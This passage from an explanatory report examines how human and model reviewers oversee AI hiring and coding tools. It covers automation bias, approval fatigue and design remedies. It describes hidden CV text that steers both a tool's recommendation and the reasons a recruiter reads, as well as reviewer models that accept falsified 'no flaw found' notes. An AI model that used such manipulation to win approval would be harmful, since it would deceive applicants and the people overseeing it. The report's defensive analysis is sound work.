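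They also missed most of the benefit. The people they hired with the generic system completed 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for those hired without advice. Always following the advice would have raised the average to 64.8, although this is probably an overestimate because the researchers had trained the system on the same applicants. An employer therefore can't assume that recruiters who often overrule a tool are unaffected by its bias.

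The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from its study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. But recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex selected women at rates closer to men's than the AI did alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters first see 100 AI-recommended candidates, whom they may consider or skip, and then search a CV database themselves. Women's selection rate was 0.70 times men's for the top of the AI lists alone, 0.81 times when recruiters skipped the list, and 0.85 times when they used it.

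The recruiters decided when to use the list, so differences between the jobs may explain why 0.85 is higher than 0.81. Comparing candidates within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters made the recommendations fairer, at least by this measure.

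Three things could explain their success. Jobindex hides names and photographs. Its recruiters have to pick about 20 people, so they can't simply click "approve", and they learn from candidates' replies whether they chose well. The study can't separate the effects of these three things, but the employer could copy them all.

### Attacks through the reviewer

An attacker who can influence the tool's output can also influence the person who checks it. OWASP (2025) includes this risk, which it calls human-agent trust exploitation, in its list of the ten main risks for agents, and describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list, but their judgement doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

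In the employer's case, hidden text could influence both the recommendation and the reasons the recruiter reads. A persuasive reason makes her less likely to open the CV. Her approval then makes the attack harder to find, because the log records the decision as checked by a person.

To resist this, a recruiter needs information that hasn't passed through the model. The screen should show the CV as an ordinary page beside the recommendation and warn the recruiter if the extracted text contains words that aren't visible on the page. If the tool can send email, the approval request should come from the email system and list the actual recipients and attachments. An agent's description of the message isn't enough, because an attacker may have influenced it.

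Agents add another problem because they make so many requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made automated review the default on most plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the users' approval rate as 97%, but that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests were probably safe.

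Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the software site Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 14%, while an automated classifier caught 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Longer sessions may have differed in other ways, so repetition might not account for the whole drop. A full comparison would also need to show how many safe commands each blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch all 1,053.

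Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. An employer whose agent arranges 50 interviews could therefore have a recruiter approve the whole list of people and times once, instead of answering 50 requests.

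### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-tested remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's advice. In two experiments published in 2024 by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people judged simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted advice, including answering first. These methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

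People who record a provisional answer first also reject more good advice. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, perhaps because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. But a recruiter who now skims the tool's summary would take much longer if she had to read the CV first.

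### Explanations and uncertainty

Explanations help when they make an error easy to see. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. But in the law-school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Checking an argument about a legal passage takes nearly as much effort as answering the question, so readers may treat the mere presence of an argument as a sign of competence.

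By this reasoning, "No forklift licence: required" is a useful explanation because a recruiter can search the CV for the licence, whereas "Limited leadership potential" gives her nothing specific to check. Neither kind of explanation reveals a qualification that the tool left out. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had an explanation for every grade, including the grade for gender, but the discriminatory system still influenced their choices.

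Showing uncertainty can also reduce reliance. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that current language models can't reliably express uncertainty.

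Suppose the CV tool marks 1,200 of its 12,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 300 of its 600 errors. A quarter of the marked recommendations are wrong, so they deserve a careful reading. But the other 300 errors are unmarked, and recruiters may now check unmarked recommendations less carefully than before. The employer should measure how often recruiters accept wrong recommendations, separately for marked and unmarked ones. If that rate rises enough for the unmarked ones, the marking does more harm than good.

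### Training, time and second readers

Telling people about bias seems to do little. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't even lower participants' ratings of how fair the generic system was. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before they screened CVs, as some workplace courses do. Selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by about 13%. However, none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, so the result is at most a reason to run another trial.

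Practice with a system's failures looks more promising. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This was a small laboratory study, but an employer that already has a set of seeded errors could offer similar practice with little extra work. Recruiters could work through ten of the errors a month and see immediately which ones they missed.

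The case for workload limits rests mostly on common sense. Kaya and Bogers suggest that fairness may have varied from month to month because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, but they didn't test this. An extra minute per CV would take the employer 200 hours a year, so it should first compare its closed-file and live results to see whether haste is the problem.

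Second readers have a longer record in medicine. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts reviewed trials of breast screening in 2008 and found that a second radiologist, with a procedure for settling disagreements, raised cancer detection and slightly reduced unnecessary recalls. Those radiologists were reading X-rays, not checking an AI system's advice. If two recruiters each accepted 51% of wrong recommendations independently, both would accept only 26%. In practice the same misleading CVs will fool them both, and a second recruiter who can see the first one's decision has a reason to agree with it. The second recruiter should see neither that decision nor the system's recommendation.

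### Replacing the reviewer with a second model

A second model doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier did far better than people at spotting dangerous commands. But a model can also defer to another tool. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in code.

The researchers took 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program), each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The models judged them with or without notes from an analysis program, and the researchers falsified some of the notes. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, while a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. A model could detect either by reading the code. The study covered 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 judgements.

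False assurances reduced accuracy, but false alarms never did so significantly. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when it had true notes and 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. For two other models, the drop was 19 percentage points. False alarms raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the check and found it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

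When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, nearly the same share as for false alarms. In the main task it usually hadn't checked them, much like a recruiter who accepts a summary without opening the CV.

Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was only 7 points, which could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better, though it doubles the number of calls to the model. The first call checked every claim against the code, and the second made the judgement, given the refuted claims. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and didn't reduce it when the assurances were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could also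 have been chance.

Liu and Gao studied code rather than CVs and wrote the false notes themselves, so their percentages won't carry over to recruitment. The design lesson probably still applies, because a reviewing model that is given a filter's report of "no hidden text found" may not check for hidden text itself. The employer should give the second model the original CV without the first tool's output, or have it check each claim separately.

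Two models may also share weaknesses. If the supplier built both on the same language model, both may penalise career gaps. If both read the same extracted text, one hidden instruction can mislead both. The employer should test a second model with the same seeded errors it uses to test recruiters. Until the model passes, it can do narrow tasks with clear answers, such as comparing the tool's list of qualifications with the CV, and send any mismatch to a recruiter.

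### Two changes for the employer

In the illustrative closed-file test, the tool was wrong in 200 cases, and in 60 of them recruiters had made the same mistake before they saw its recommendation. So even if recruiters had never abandoned a right answer, they would have accepted 30% of the wrong recommendations, more than the employer's limit of 25%. The employer has to improve recruiters' first answers as well as keep them from switching from right answers to the tool's wrong ones.

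It could start by having recruiters in the live queue check each essential requirement before the recommendation appears, marking whether the CV meets it and where. Recruiters would then decide first and know what to look for. At two minutes per CV, this takes 400 hours a year.

The other change applies when a recruiter wants to advance an applicant whom the tool recommends rejecting. The recruiter may no longer reject that applicant alone. A second recruiter, who sees only the CV and the requirements, makes the decision. If the tool recommends rejecting 70% of applicants and recruiters disagree with it as often as they did in the test, about 2,300 CVs a year will need a second review, which would take about 190 hours at five minutes each.

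The retest should use fresh CVs and include the second reader, because the limit applies to errors that reach applicants. Using the same margin calculation as before, the whole range will fall below 25% only if the two recruiters together let through at most about 35 of 200 wrong recommendations. The employer can use the first answers to judge whether the checklist helped and the final answers to judge whether the second reader did, so it can keep one change and drop the other.

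Both changes will probably increase the share of correct recommendations that recruiters overrule, which, at 5%, already exceeds the 4% limit. Managers should decide before the retest how much of an increase they will accept. If they allow 8%, recruiters could overrule 342 more correct recommendations a year, mostly leading to unnecessary interviews, while accepting about 200 fewer errors.

If each of those interviews takes an hour, the two changes use about 930 of the 1,000 hours the tool was supposed to save. The tool would then save almost no time, and the employer would be keeping it to make better decisions. That may still be worthwhile, but it isn't why most employers buy such a tool.

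### When to stop relying on review

Because recruiters accepted 51% of the tool's wrong recommendations, the employer should already have stopped presenting human review as a safeguard. It can truthfully tell applicants that a recruiter makes the final decision, but it shouldn't suggest that recruiters catch most of the tool's errors. After a successful retest, the employer can say that they do, but only for the kinds of error tested.

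The employer should remove the tool if recruiters fail two retests and the tool's errors would exceed the managers' limit if nobody corrected them. This tool makes 600 errors a year and the limit is 150, so the employer would have to remove it after the second failed retest. A tool that was wrong 1% of the time would make 120 errors a year, so the employer could keep it even if recruiters caught none of them, provided it also passed the tests for bias and attacks.

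Even then, an employer in the EU couldn't simply remove the recruiters. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al.) notes that data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, token human involvement doesn't avoid this rule, so a recruiter who approves everything may not count as a human decision-maker.
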